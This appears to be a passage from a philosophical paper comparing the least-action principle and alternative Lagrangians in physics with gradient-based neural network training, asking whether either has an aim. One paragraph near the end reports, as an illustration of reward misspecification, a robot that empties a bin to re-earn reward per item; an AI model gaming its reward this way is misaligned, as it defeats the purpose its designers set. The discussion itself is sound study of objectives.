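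To define the action, they need a second field whose curl gives the flow, and many such fields give the same flow. They conclude that the Lagrangian and the action "do not directly encode physical properties of the system". But switching between these fields only adds a total derivative to the Lagrangian. A believer in thrift can reply that thrift depends only on how the actions of different paths compare, and a total derivative doesn't change that comparison.

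Alternative Lagrangians do affect the comparison, so they answer this reply. They also cast doubt on what Carcassi and Aidala consider physical: the flow and a rule for counting the states in a region. With the thrown ball's usual Lagrangian, the count is the region's area in the plane of height and velocity, but with the alternative built from the square of the energy, each small area counts in proportion to the ball's energy. Both counts stay constant as the ball moves, so its motion does not show which is right.

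Friction raises the same difficulty. Carcassi and Aidala give a damped oscillator as an example that breaks their assumption, because its states crowd together as it comes to rest. If γ is 0.1 per second, a patch of positions and velocities shrinks to 37 per cent of its area in ten seconds. But with Caldirola and Kanai's Lagrangian, the momentum is the velocity times a growing factor, so the same patch keeps its area in the plane of position and momentum. Whether states are conserved therefore depends on which Lagrangian we use to define momentum. Carcassi and Aidala could answer that the way to count states comes from statistical mechanics, the theory of heat and large collections of particles. That is reasonable, but the evidence would then no longer come from the motion of a single system.

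### Choosing by simplicity or symmetry

A physicist has good reason to prefer ½v² to v² + v⁴, because it is simpler. For the two equal oscillators, the product Lagrangian ẋẏ − xy also has fewer terms than the sum. But in the coordinates (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, the product becomes the difference Lagrangian, which has as many terms as the sum. Simplicity therefore depends partly on our choice of coordinates, which does not affect how the weights move.

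Philosophers have met a similar problem in choosing between the Lagrangian formulation of mechanics, which describes states by velocities, and the Hamiltonian, which uses momenta. French (2011), in *Metaphysical underdetermination*, sees problems with choosing the more fruitful formulation or the one with less surplus structure, and prefers to emphasize the structure they share. If we apply this advice to alternative Lagrangians, the obvious shared structure is the equation of motion.

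Symmetry is a better criterion. Suppose we require all observers in uniform motion to use the same Lagrangian F(v) for a free particle, apart from a total derivative. In Newton's physics, changing observers adds a constant u to every velocity, so F(v + u) − F(v) must be a constant plus a multiple of v. This holds for every u only if F is quadratic, which leaves ½v² and its trivial variants. In relativity, velocities combine differently, and requiring all observers to agree on the action leads to √(1 − v²/c²).

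Both rules for changing observers turn steady motion into steady motion, so dv/dt = 0 is compatible with either. Physicists decided between the two rules by studying light and fast particles. Symmetry can therefore single out a Lagrangian only with evidence beyond the free particle's motion.

Rotational symmetry does not always single out one Lagrangian. For example, we can add to a planet's usual Lagrangian κ times the rate at which its direction from the Sun turns, where κ is any positive constant. The integral of the new term is κ times the length of the curve the planet traces on the sky, as seen from the Sun. Since the planet stays in one plane, this curve follows a great circle, which already makes the length stationary. The new term increases the planet's angular momentum by κ but leaves the orbit unchanged, provided the planet isn't moving straight towards or away from the Sun. The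 term isn't a total derivative, because the length depends on the route, so the two Lagrangians are alternatives with the same rotational symmetry.

A defender of purpose could say that the right Lagrangian is the one whose symmetries explain the conservation laws. Shi (2025), in *Are Symmetry Principles Meta-Laws?*, describes a dispute about such explanations. Lange holds that symmetries are meta-laws, which would still have held if the ordinary laws had been different. Sheldon Smith replied in 2008 with a non-standard Lagrangian, which he claimed shows that angular momentum can be conserved without rotational symmetry. The product Lagrangian is a similar case, because Noether's theorem derives the conservation of angular momentum from its symmetry under a squeeze instead of a rotation. Brown (2020), in *Do symmetries "explain" conservation principles?*, finds pragmatic reasons for privileging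 symmetries but denies that these reasons strictly justify treating symmetries as the explanation. Pragmatic reasons can guide a physicist's choice of Lagrangian, but they don't show that the chosen Lagrangian plays any role in the planet's motion.

### Choosing by coupling

We can also connect the system to something else and see which Lagrangians still work. In *Classical Mechanics Is Lagrangian; It Is Not Hamiltonian*, Curiel (2011) characterizes a classical system partly by the interactions it could have, which gives us a reason to take such tests seriously. On this view, how two weights would affect each other is a fact about them even when nothing connects them.

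The result depends on the interaction. The table shows what happens to the three Lagrangians for two equal oscillators when we keep the kinetic part fixed but can adjust the terms without velocities.

| Interaction | Sum | Product | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside force on x that depends only on time | works | works | works |
| Extra potential energy εxy | works | works | fails |
| Extra potential energy εx²y² | works | fails | fails |

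If an outside force f(t) acts on the first weight, all three Lagrangians still give the correct equations of motion once we add fx to the sum and the difference, and fy to the product.

The extra potential energy εxy has the same effect as the weak connecting spring did earlier. It excludes the difference Lagrangian but leaves an adjusted version of the product,

ẋẏ − xy − ½ε(x² + y²).

Some alternatives would remain even if we connected more weights with ordinary springs. Such a system always moves as a combination of independent oscillations, called normal modes. We can multiply the Lagrangian of each mode by any nonzero number without changing the motions. Our two weights swing together in one mode and in opposite directions in the other. If we reverse the sign of the second mode's Lagrangian, we get the surviving version of the product.

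The potential energy εx²y² does remove them. The third Helmholtz condition becomes

2xy(g₁₁ − g₂₂) + (x² − y²)g₁₂ = 0.

No force here depends on velocity, so the entries of g stay constant while x and y change. Unless the point (x, y) moves along a straight line through the centre, the condition can hold throughout the motion only if g₁₁ = g₂₂ and g₁₂ = 0. The fourth condition then prevents g₁₁ from depending on velocity, so it is a plain number, and only the usual Lagrangian remains, apart from trivial changes.

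Coupling can therefore defeat the second premise, and real interactions are rarely as simple as ideal springs. The courier's aim stays the same when the roads change, but the coupled weights have a new action, with an added term. This counts against the reply, which a believer in purpose could make, that the weights were aiming at the sum all along and the coupling revealed it. The kinetic part, ½(ẋ² + ẏ²), carries over, and it reflects how strongly each weight resists acceleration. So we have learned about the weights' inertia, which doesn't require an aim. For small ε, the surviving action also stops being a minimum after about half a swing, as before.

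Curiel argues that classical systems have exactly the structure of Lagrangian mechanics, but he doesn't think Lagrangian mechanics has to start from a variational principle. We can instead impose the Euler–Lagrange equations as the general form of the equations of motion. So someone can accept that a system is Lagrangian without supposing that it makes an action stationary in order to reach some end.

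### Choosing by quantum theory

Different Lagrangians can give exactly the same classical motions and still lead to different quantum theories. Kochan calls this the quantization ambiguity. In 1950, Eugene Wigner asked a related question, whether the equations of motion determine the quantum rules for position and momentum. He found that for the harmonic oscillator they do not, because they leave its lowest energy undetermined. In 1966, Currie and Saletan studied the different Hamiltonians that give a particle in one dimension the same classical motions.

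An experiment could distinguish the two Lagrangians for the pair of oscillators. Under the usual quantum rules, a coordinate and its momentum can't both have definite values. With the sum Lagrangian, the momentum for x is ẋ, so the first weight can't have both a definite position and a definite velocity. With the product Lagrangian, the momentum for x is ẏ, so the first weight could have both, but its position and the second weight's velocity could not both be definite. Trapped ions, which oscillate much like weights on springs, behave as the sum Lagrangian predicts.

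Quantum evidence can also exclude the extra term that rotational symmetry allowed for the planet. An electron circling a proton has the same two Lagrangians. Under Niels Bohr's 1913 rule, its angular momentum is a whole multiple of ħ. If κ is 0.1ħ, the motion itself contributes only 0.9ħ in the lowest orbit and 1.9ħ in the next. The energy difference between the two orbits would then be 13.0 electronvolts instead of 10.2, which would put hydrogen's ultraviolet line at about 95 nanometres instead of the observed 122.

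This tests the Lagrangian and Bohr's rule together. Someone who wanted to keep the extra term could apply the rule to the angular momentum without κ and get the right line. But then κ would have no effect on the result, so there would be no reason to include it.

Hojman and colleagues agree that only theories whose predictions experiments confirm are of physical interest, but they object that this reply assumes only one of the possible structures occurs in nature. Their counterexample is a charged particle that moves in a magnetic field and is also pulled towards a centre. The same classical equations lead to one quantum theory in which the particle's two position coordinates can both be definite at the same time, and another in which they can't. Hojman and colleagues are right that the classical equations don't determine which theory is correct. But physicists' study of both theories doesn't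 show that any actual particle obeys both.

So quantum theory provides the kind of fact the first premise requires. It also limits Mohamed Akram's conclusion to classical mechanics, because differences in action affect how quantum contributions combine, and experiments can detect the effect.

However, this role doesn't resemble an aim. In Feynman's sum over paths, the action sets the angle of each path's arrow, and a path with less action doesn't get a longer arrow. If we reverse the sign of every action, each arrow becomes its mirror image, and if we also mirror the starting wave function, every probability stays the same. Quantum experiments therefore can't determine whether a true path has the least action or the greatest, and Euler's remark that the difference is of no consequence in nature still holds.

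### Settling for any action at all

Formal teleology avoids the problem because it requires only that some action exist. But this may be a very weak claim. For systems with one coordinate, it excludes nothing. Struyve (2023), in *Scope of the action principle*, points out that if we allow auxiliary variables, even laws that otherwise have no action acquire one immediately. He applies this to Bohmian mechanics, a version of quantum theory in which particles always have definite positions. In one approach he finds particularly interesting, the auxiliary variables are gauge variables, which we can change without changing anything physical, so we learn little about the particles from an action built with them.

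If we allow only the original positions as coordinates, formal teleology excludes laws such as Douglas's, but then one system counts as teleological and an almost identical one does not.

Carcassi and Aidala's work suggests a more substantial claim. They argue that the principle is equivalent to three assumptions about a system:

- Its evolution is deterministic and reversible.
- Its degrees of freedom are independent.
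- Its path through space is enough to reconstruct its full state, including momentum.

These assumptions do exclude some systems, at least once we have settled how to count states. A formal teleologist could accept them as the principle's factual content. But none of them refers to an end or a best outcome, so calling them teleological adds nothing.

### Which conclusion follows

The argument from alternative Lagrangians could support any of three conclusions: that the system has no aim, that it has an aim that cannot be inferred from its motion, or that the question has no determinate answer.

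We can conclude from non-uniqueness that a system has no aim only if we also assume that its motions alone could settle what it aims at. But coupling and quantum experiments show that other physical facts can favour one action. We could instead argue that none of these facts amounts to an aim. That seems right for a ball, which has no brain or plan, but the reasons for it don't depend on the existence of alternative Lagrangians.

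To conclude that there is no determinate answer, we need a view about when two descriptions are equivalent. Barrett, in *Equivalent and Inequivalent Formulations of Classical Mechanics*, shows that the dynamics of a Lagrangian system determine neither its Lagrangian nor its energy, even up to an added constant. He argues that in choosing a standard of equivalence, we also decide which features of a theory describe the world, namely those that equivalent versions share. If Lagrangians that give the same motions are equivalent, asking which one the ball really follows is like asking whether its height is really in metres or feet. If equivalent descriptions must have exactly the same Lagrangian, the question makes sense. The premises don't determine which standard to use. And if no fact settles which quantity the ball aims at, the first premise implies that the ball has no such aim, not that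 it has an indeterminate one.

The premises give no reason to think that a system has an aim at all, so they cannot establish that it has a hidden one. They support only the claim that if a system with alternative Lagrangians aims at making some action stationary, its motions do not reveal which one. This is enough to answer Maupertuis, who offered the principle as evidence of God's design. It does not refute someone who believes in that design for other reasons, or rule out what Euler hoped for in 1744, that somebody would derive the principle from nature's purposes.

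## Training as motion that has several actions

A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, a list of numbers that can run to billions. Training changes these numbers step by step, so we can treat the whole list, θ, as a position and training as its motion. At each step the training program computes the loss f(θ), usually a measure of the network's errors on some examples, and its gradient ∇f, which points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The simplest method, gradient descent, subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters. As the steps shrink, this becomes gradient flow:

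θ̇ = −∇f(θ).

Under gradient flow, the position of the parameters determines their velocity, whereas a ball can pass through the same place at any velocity. Gradient flow also has an action, but that action does not determine whether the loss goes down or up.

### One equation for descent and ascent

Take the Lagrangian

L = ½|θ̇ + ∇f|².

It is never negative, and it is zero throughout only if the parameters follow gradient flow. Gradient flow therefore gives this action its lowest possible value for any loss and any length of time, whereas the motion of a weight on a spring is not guaranteed to minimize its action.

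If we multiply out the square, we get

L = ½|θ̇|² + ½|∇f|² + θ̇·∇f.

The last term is df/dt, the rate at which the loss changes along the path. It is a total time derivative, so it makes no difference when both endpoints are fixed. Gradient ascent, θ̇ = ∇f, raises the loss, and its Lagrangian is ½|θ̇ − ∇f|², which differs only in the sign of df/dt. The Lagrangians for lowering and raising the loss are therefore trivially equivalent, and both give

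θ̈ = ∇(½|∇f|²).

For a single parameter with f = θ², the gradient is 2θ and the equation of motion is θ̈ = 4θ. Starting from θ = 1, descent gives θ = e^(−2t) and ascent gives θ = e^(2t). Both solve the equation. The table shows each solution over one unit of time.

| Path | Final θ | Final loss | Action for descent | Action for ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e^(−2t) | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0 | 1.96 |
| e^(2t) | 7.39 | 54.6 | 107.2 | 0 |

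No path from 1 to 7.39 in that time has a descent action lower than 107.2. Each path in the table minimizes both actions among paths with the same endpoints.

The equation also has solutions that are neither descent nor ascent. If θ must start and end at 1, it falls to 0.65 and then returns, so the loss falls for the first half of the time and rises for the second.

We can distinguish descent from ascent again by giving the initial velocity. At θ = 1, a velocity of −2 leads to descent and a velocity of 2 to ascent. We can also distinguish them by leaving the final endpoint free. The boundary term in the change of the action must then vanish at the finish. For the descent Lagrangian, this means θ̇ + ∇f = 0 there, which only descent satisfies. Similarly, only ascent satisfies the condition for the ascent Lagrangian. If we drop df/dt, the parameter has to finish at rest, which it does at θ =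 0.27. We could ignore df/dt before, but with a free endpoint it determines the motion, because it adds the final loss to the action or subtracts it.

Actual training takes separate steps, and then descent and ascent match only approximately. With f = θ² and a step size of 0.1, each step of descent multiplies θ by 0.8. The sum of ½(b − 0.8a)² over successive positions a and b is a discrete action that descent reduces to zero. The discrete version of the Euler–Lagrange equations that Barbero-Liñán and colleagues use then gives

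0.8θₖ₊₁ − 1.64θₖ + 0.8θₖ₋₁ = 0.

Its solutions change by a factor of 0.8 or 1.25 per step. Multiplying by 1.25 undoes a descent step, whereas a step of gradient ascent multiplies θ by 1.2.

### Different losses, one equation

Losses can share a second-order equation even when they are not negatives of each other. The equation depends on the loss f only through |∇f|². With two parameters x and y, |∇f|² equals x² + y² for each of the losses ½(x² + y²), ½(x² − y²) and xy. All three therefore give ẍ = x and ÿ = y, although only ½(x² + y²) has a minimum. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0.5, gradient flow on each loss gives the following results after one unit of time.

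| Loss | Starting velocity | Final position | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½(x² + y²) | (−1, −0.5) | (0.37, 0.18) | 0.63 to 0.08 |
| ½(x² − y²) | (−1, 0.5) | (0.37, 1.36) | 0.38 to −0.86 |
| xy | (−0.5, −1) | (0.96, −0.40) | 0.50 to −0.39 |

The starting velocity separates the three losses here, but it doesn't always. From x = 1 and y = 0, the parameters move straight along the x axis to the origin under both ½(x² + y²) and ½(x² − y²), so that run can't distinguish the two losses, though runs from every starting point would. If we know that a motion is gradient flow and know its velocity everywhere, we also know ∇f everywhere, which determines the loss up to a constant. The second-order equation alone leaves the loss much less certain.

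### Momentum and the sign of the loss

Many training methods keep some of the previous step's velocity, which engineers call momentum. In continuous time the parameters then obey

θ̈ + γθ̇ + ∇f = 0,

where γ measures friction. This is the equation of a damped weight with the loss as its potential energy, so Caldirola and Kanai's method supplies a Lagrangian:

L = e^(γt)(½|θ̇|² − f).

The loss enters the action with a minus sign, so time spent at high loss lowers the action, just as time spent high up does for the ball.

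Suppose f = ½θ² and γ = 1. If the parameter stays at θ = 0, where the loss is lowest, the action is zero. If it instead moves to θ = 1 and back along a half sine wave over five units of time, the loss is higher throughout the motion, yet the action falls to −2.4. Moving to θ = 2 and back in the same time lowers it to −9.5. We therefore can't interpret this action as a quantity that training keeps small by keeping the loss small.

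If we give the parameters a mass m and set the friction to 1, their motion approaches gradient flow, with velocity −∇f, as m shrinks to zero. *On Accelerated Methods in Optimization* (2015) describes a rescaled gradient flow as the "massless limit" of such a motion. But the factor in the Lagrangian becomes e^(t/m), which grows without bound as m shrinks, so taking this limit does not give the action ½|θ̇ + ∇f|².

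### Accelerated methods

Yurii Nesterov published the most studied momentum method in 1983. For a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, the error after k steps shrinks in proportion to 1/k with gradient descent and 1/k² with Nesterov's method. In continuous time, its friction is 3/t, so it weakens as training goes on, and the Lagrangian is t³(½|θ̇|² − f).

Andre Wibisono, Ashia Wilson and Michael Jordan generalized this in 2016 to a family they called Bregman Lagrangians, which can also use measures of distance between parameters other than the usual one. According to *Practical Perspectives on Symplectic Accelerated Optimization* (2022), changing the rate at which time runs turns one member of the family into another, and in continuous time the family includes motions whose error falls as any chosen power of 1/t. Some of these motions differ only in how fast they follow the same curve, so a program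 that takes separate steps does not automatically achieve the same rates.

Jordan wrote in 2018 that the resulting path "optimizes" the action. Zhang, Orvieto and Daneshmand (2021), in *Rethinking the Variational Interpretation of Nesterov's Accelerated Method*, checked this claim with Jacobi's test and found that it is often false. For a quadratic loss with largest curvature k, Nesterov's path is a saddle point of the action over any interval longer than √(40/k). If the friction is instead a constant γ, the path is always a minimum when γ is at least 2√k, but with less friction it is a minimum only over intervals up to 2π/√(4k − γ²).

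But the fast methods use less friction. Suppose the loss has curvature 100 in one direction and 1 in another. The usual choice for fast convergence is γ = 2. A parameter released from rest in the shallow direction then covers 90 per cent of the distance to the minimum in 3.9 units of time, but its path has the least action only over intervals of up to 0.32 units. With γ = 20 the path has the least action over any interval, but covering the same distance takes 46 units of time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that minimizing this action can't be why accelerated methods are fast.

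They suggest that another Lagrangian might do better, and they point out that many Lagrangians give Nesterov's equation. But the ones they write down are trivially equivalent to the original, so the path remains a saddle point. Lagrangians that are not trivially equivalent would not help either, because neighbouring solutions meet again at the same conjugate point whichever Lagrangian we use, and beyond that point no Lagrangian in the same variables can make the path a minimum.

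Zhang and colleagues also expected that Nesterov's path would eventually become a minimum of the action if the loss flattens out near its lowest point, as |θ|⁴ and |θ|⁶ do, but they could not prove it. Morteza and Wright showed in *When Are Nesterov Trajectories Eventually Locally Minimizing?* (2026) that flattening is not enough. Among losses proportional to a power of |θ| with an exponent of at least 2, the path eventually becomes a minimum of the action only for the fourth power, if the parameter starts away from the loss's lowest point.

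Their explanation is that the curvature matters only through its product with t². If this product stays below 1, the action is a minimum. For f = ¼θ⁴ and a start at θ = 1, the path is θ = 1/(1 + t²/8), and the product stays below 1 after about t = 13. For f = θ⁶/6, the curvature also shrinks to zero, but only in proportion to 1/t², so the product settles near 3.75. The path is then a saddle point over any late interval whose end time is about seven times its start time. For powers between 2 and 4, θ keeps swinging across the minimum of f.

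### Noise gives the action a measurable role

A training program usually computes the gradient from a small random sample of its data at each step, which makes the motion partly random. In 1953, Lars Onsager and Stefan Machlup derived an action for random motion of this kind. *A Machine Learning Framework for Computing the Most Probable Paths* (2020) notes that their result covered linear forces and constant noise, and others have since extended it.

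Suppose the noise is weak, equally strong in every direction, and adds variance ν per unit of time. The weight of a path is then roughly

exp(−S/ν), with S = ∫ ½|θ̇ + ∇f|² dt.

This is the earlier gradient-flow action, and *Transporting Baguettes With Minimal Action* (2025) uses the same form for particles that jostle in a fluid. *Early warning prediction* (2026) explains that the weight determines how likely the parameters are to stay within a thin tube around the path. This is because the velocity would be −∇f without noise, so noise has to supply any difference, and larger pushes from noise are rarer.

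Because ½|θ̇ + ∇f|² equals ½|θ̇ − ∇f|² + 2 df/dt, raising the loss by some amount requires an action of at least twice that amount. Gradient ascent requires exactly that minimum, so it is the most likely way for noise to move the parameters uphill. If ν is 0.05, a climb of 0.1 in the loss has a weight of e⁻⁴, or about 0.018, and a climb of 0.2 has a weight of about 0.0003. Chemists use the same fact to find how a molecule changes from one stable shape to another. *Follow the MEP* (2025) fixes both shapes in advance, which allows a modified action with the same minimum.

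When training is noisy, experiments could distinguish Lagrangians that are equivalent for motion without noise. Doubling the action would change the weight of the smaller climb from e⁻⁴ to e⁻⁸, which could be tested by repeating the training enough times and counting the runs that made the climb. Dropping df/dt would also change the relative weights of runs that finish in different places. *Action-Minimization Meets Generative Modeling* (2025) calls this action the stochastic analogue of least action. A path with less action has more weight here, unlike in Feynman's sum over paths.

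In real training, the noise is stronger in some directions than in others. Veiga, Remizova and Macris (2024), in *Stochastic Gradient Flow Dynamics of Test Risk and its Exact Solution*, allow for this by weighting the departure from gradient flow in each direction by the inverse of the noise there. Some directions may have no noise, so they add a little everywhere and remove it at the end of the calculation. They find that runs usually stay within a distance of gradient flow proportional to the square root of the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Their derivation is not fully rigorous, but its predictions for a simple model agreed well with simulated training.

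### What noisy training favours in the long run

Unequal noise can also change which parameters training favours. Suppose f = ½(x² + y²) and the noise in x has four times the variance of the noise in y. In the long run, the parameters spend most of their time where x²/8 + ½y² is small. They are as likely to be near x = 2, y = 0, where the loss is 2, as near x = 0, y = 1, where it is 0.5.

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, studied this effect in general. They define a potential Φ from how often noisy training visits each set of parameters in the long run, with Φ lowest at the parameters it visits most. They prove that Φ equals the loss only if the noise is equally strong in every direction. In several small image-recognition networks, they found that the noise was confined to roughly 1 per cent of the directions.

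They also argue that the most likely paths are closed loops, along which Φ stays constant. For a quadratic loss with constant noise, the parameters circulate this way when the directions of strongest noise don't line up with the directions of curvature. In the same cases, the cross term of the weighted action is no longer a total derivative, so descent and ascent no longer share a second-order equation.

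To look for loops, Chaudhari and Soatto trained a small network on shrunken images of handwritten digits for 100,000 passes through the data. The parameters' motion had slow, regular components that pure jitter would not produce. But a slow drift could produce a similar signal. The gradient was also still shrinking during the run, so the parameters may not have settled into the long-run behaviour that the theory assumes. The theory also assumes that the circulating part of the motion neither spreads the parameters out nor gathers them together. Chaudhari and Soatto acknowledge that people usually train deep networks for only a few passes.

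In their clearest example of a loop, which has two parameters, training circles a saddle point instead of settling in either of two valleys. They built it by adding a rotating force to the gradient of Φ while keeping the noise equal in every direction. But the sum of that gradient and the rotating force is not the gradient of any function, so the example shows how an update without a loss behaves, not how a loss with unequal noise does.

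### Updates that no loss produces

A simple test for whether an update comes from a loss f uses the Jacobian of the parameters' velocity v(θ), which is the matrix of derivatives ∂vᵢ/∂θⱼ. If v = −∇f, each entry is −∂²f/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ. The order of differentiation doesn't matter, so the matrix must be symmetric.

A game between two players fails this test. One player controls x and lowers xy, while the other controls y and raises it:

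ẋ = −y and ẏ = x.

The derivative of ẋ with respect to y is −1, and the derivative of ẏ with respect to x is 1. Because these differ, no function of x and y has this update as its gradient. The players circle forever, and xy keeps oscillating.

Yet differentiating once more gives ẍ = −x and ÿ = −y, the equations for two equal weights on springs. The sum, product and difference Lagrangians all apply, so the game has at least three actions even though it has no loss. The same equations describe the game with the players' roles exchanged, where the motion goes around the circle in the other direction.

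The game also has an action of the kind that gradient flow minimizes, because ½|θ̇ − v|² is zero along any update v, whether or not v comes from a loss. The cross term −θ̇·v is a total derivative only when v is a gradient. In the game v is not a gradient, and exchanging the players' roles changes the second-order equations. The symmetry of the Jacobian therefore also determines whether an update and its reverse can share this kind of action.

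If the players have momentum, the signs in the Lagrangian must differ between them. *Unifying Variational View of Accelerated Primal-Dual Methods* (2026) treats problems in which some variables lower a function and others raise it. It gives each variable its own Lagrangian, where the function has a minus sign if the variable lowers it and a plus sign if the variable raises it.

### Policy gradients

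Updates without a loss also occur in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards for its actions. Policy gradient methods adjust the probabilities of these actions. Researchers often discount later rewards by a factor δ for each step of delay. The correct gradient of the discounted total uses this factor twice, first to discount the rewards that follow each action and again to give later actions less weight. Many programs omit the second use.

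Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that the resulting update need not be the gradient of anything. In their example, the program makes up to two choices. With probability p it continues past the first, and with probability q it then makes the choice that earns a reward of 1. Each probability has its own parameter, θ₁ for p and θ₂ for q, and the expected updates are

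δ p(1 − p)q for θ₁ and p q(1 − q) for θ₂.

If both probabilities are one half and δ is 0.9, the derivative of the θ₁ update with respect to θ₂ is 0.056 and the derivative of the θ₂ update with respect to θ₁ is 0.063, so the Jacobian is not symmetric.

But if we divide the update for θ₁ by δ, the pair becomes the gradient of pq, the expected reward without discounting. Like the equation for a damped weight, the update fails the strict test but passes once we allow a multiplier. It also raises the expected reward at every step. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats such updates as biased approximations to the gradient of the undiscounted reward.

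Multipliers also make the loss less certain. The motion ẋ = −2x, ẏ = −y is gradient flow on x² + ½y², but ½(x² + y²) gives the same motion if the program doubles the x part of each step. Many training programs rescale each parameter's step separately, so even if we know the motion completely, we can determine the loss only if we also know the rescaling.

Nota and Thomas examined eight popular policy gradient algorithms and found that all of them omit the reduced weight for later actions. Only one of the original papers mentioned the omission, and two wrongly described the update as the gradient of the discounted reward. In an October 2026 revision, Nota and Thomas caution that their proof does not cover the complete algorithms, which may reuse old data or follow the gradient of a temporary objective while holding the data fixed.

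An update that fails the test can still be useful. Nota and Thomas cite temporal-difference learning, a method for predicting future rewards, whose update is not generally a gradient. It still converges under standard conditions when the policy is fixed and the predictions depend linearly on the parameters, and the error of the resulting answer has a known bound.

Passing the test does not guarantee a good result either. In another of the paper's examples, a single parameter sets the probability p of choosing the same action in every state, and δ is zero. The average immediate reward at the start is 2p − 1 and the total reward is 198p − 99, so both are highest when p = 1. The update is −2p(1 − p), which drives p towards zero and the total towards −99, the worst possible. This update is the gradient of −2p. With one parameter, every smooth update is a gradient, just as every motion with one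 coordinate has a Lagrangian.

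## What the dispute teaches about the objective of training

Anyone who ran the program that drives the total reward to −99 would have wanted a high total, but the program's update still follows the gradient of −2p. The claim that training "tries" to raise the reward is therefore true of the person but false of the update. The more common claim that training "tries" to lower the loss is ambiguous in the same way.

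Someone who says that training aims to minimize a loss may mean that the designers want a low loss, or something they expect a low loss to bring. They may mean that the loss has a causal role, because the program computes it or its gradient and changes the parameters accordingly. Or they may mean that the training process has an aim of its own, beyond what the designers want and what the program computes. Whether a trained model has goals is a separate question.

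Maupertuis offered least action as evidence of a designer. We don't need such evidence for a training run, because we can ask the people who set it up. The physics dispute is more useful for deciding whether training itself has an aim. Philosophers of physics and people who write about AI have mostly discussed purpose separately, and there seems to be no detailed comparison of least action with training.

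### The loss comes before the run

Physicists usually know how a ball moves before they look for a Lagrangian. Training goes in the opposite order. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes a sequence in which engineers first specify the network and the objective function, then look for good parameters, for example by minimizing that function.

Replacing the loss can change the training run. If the loss is θ² and the step size is 0.1, gradient descent moves the parameter from 1 to 0.8. If we replace the loss with (θ − 3)², the same program moves it from 1 to 1.4. But when a physicist replaces the ball's usual Lagrangian with an alternative that gives the same motion, only the calculations change. The loss is a cause of the run, whereas nobody has shown that an action causes the ball's flight. We can also read the loss in the code instead of inferring it from the parameter's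 motion.

This is the main difference between the two cases, so the fact that the ball's motion doesn't determine its Lagrangian is no reason to doubt which loss a training program uses.

However, the loss corresponds more closely to potential energy than to the action. It has a value for each setting of the parameters, whereas an action has a value for a whole path, and it took the place of potential energy in the equation for training with momentum. Changing the potential energy also changes motion in physics, as when a weight moves differently on a stiffer spring. The counterpart of Hamilton's action is a quantity such as ∫ ½|θ̇ + ∇f|² dt, which ordinary training programs never compute. The objections to Maupertuis would apply almost unchanged to a claim that training economizes this quantity. The claim that training lowers the loss is more like the claim that a ball rolling to rest in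 a bowl lowers its potential energy, which is true but would lead few people to conclude that the ball has an aim.

The loss also has a limited causal role, because gradient descent uses only its slope. For the loss θ² and a learning rate of 0.1, the program only needs to subtract 0.2θ at each step, and adding 100 to the loss would not change any step. The designers care whether the loss is low, but its value doesn't affect the update.

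Sometimes researchers do have to work out the objective from the update, much as physicists do with a Lagrangian. Optical neural networks compute with light, which makes their calculations noisy. When engineers train a simulation of one, each step uses a single example and a single random sample of the noise. *In situ fine-tuning of in silico trained Optical Neural Networks* (2025) identifies the function that these steps minimize by analyzing where they lead in the long run. That function is the squared error averaged over both the data and the noise.

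Suppose a network with one parameter w should output 1, but noise makes it output w(1 + N), where N has mean zero and variance 0.25. The average squared error is then (1 − w)² + 0.25w², which is lowest at w = 0.8 instead of at 1, the best value without noise. The code contains only the error for one sample at a time, so we can't get 0.8 from it without this calculation. But the researchers start from a known update rule, which Maupertuis didn't have when he tried to explain motion.

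We can't infer what the designers want from the loss either. The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) explains that the overall training loss does not define the desirable solution, so engineers need an update that tends to lower the loss more than they need one that reaches its minimum. A network can achieve a very low loss by memorizing its training examples, so engineers who want it to handle new ones may stop training early.

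*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) points out that reward functions in reinforcement learning often mix people's ends with the means they believe will achieve them. For example, someone who wants a tidy floor might reward a robot for each item it puts in a bin. The robot could then earn more reward by emptying the bin onto the floor and starting again, because the training program uses only the number of items, not the designer's purpose.

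### The deeper valley that makes no difference

The mathematics did not show whether the least-action principle or the step-by-step equation explains the ball's flight. We know more about training, because a computer carries out the update one step at a time and we can read its instructions. A small enough step lowers the loss, but, as *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) notes, the effect of many steps is not obvious.

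Take the loss

f = 3θ⁴ + 4θ³ − 12θ² + 32.

The loss has one valley at θ = 1, where its value is 27, and a deeper one at θ = −2, where it is zero. From θ = 0.5, gradient flow moves right and settles at 1. If we changed the loss for negative θ so that the deeper valley became a hill, the run from 0.5 would stay exactly the same. The lowest possible loss therefore does not help explain this run. A person who knew about the deeper valley and wanted the lowest loss would have gone left, over the hump at zero.

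The local rule alone causes the changes in training, and we have better grounds for saying so than we had with the ball. But a local rule can still use information about distant consequences. A program that trains a network to play Go may wait for the result of a game before making the winner's moves more likely, including moves from hundreds of turns earlier. The result explains the update as an ordinary earlier cause, because the game is already over when the program makes the update.

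### Where a run settles

A stronger argument that training has an aim is that it often recovers from interference. Alex Flint used this kind of recovery to define optimization in *The ground of optimization* (2020). In Flint's account, an optimizing system tends to move from a broad set of starting configurations towards a much smaller target set, even if something disturbs it on the way.

Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². If someone changes the current estimate from 1.2 to 3, the later steps bring it back to 1.414. This works for only some of the numbers the computer can represent, not all of them as Flint assumes. With Flint's step size of 0.001, changing the estimate to −1 sends it to −1.414 instead, and changing it to 30 makes it grow without limit.

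By this definition, a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley is an optimizing system, and so is a growing tree. A satellite is not, because after a small push it stays in its new orbit. The satellite and the ball both obey the least-action principle, so having an action does not make a system an optimizer in Flint's sense. A system can also be an optimizer without having a loss. For example, temporal-difference learning can converge reliably even though its update is not the gradient of any function.

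Flint's test therefore identifies a real property of many training runs that the existence of an action does not. But passing the test doesn't establish that a system has an aim, since a ball in a valley also passes. Flint leaves open whether optimization requires intention, and argues that most optimizing systems have no central mind.

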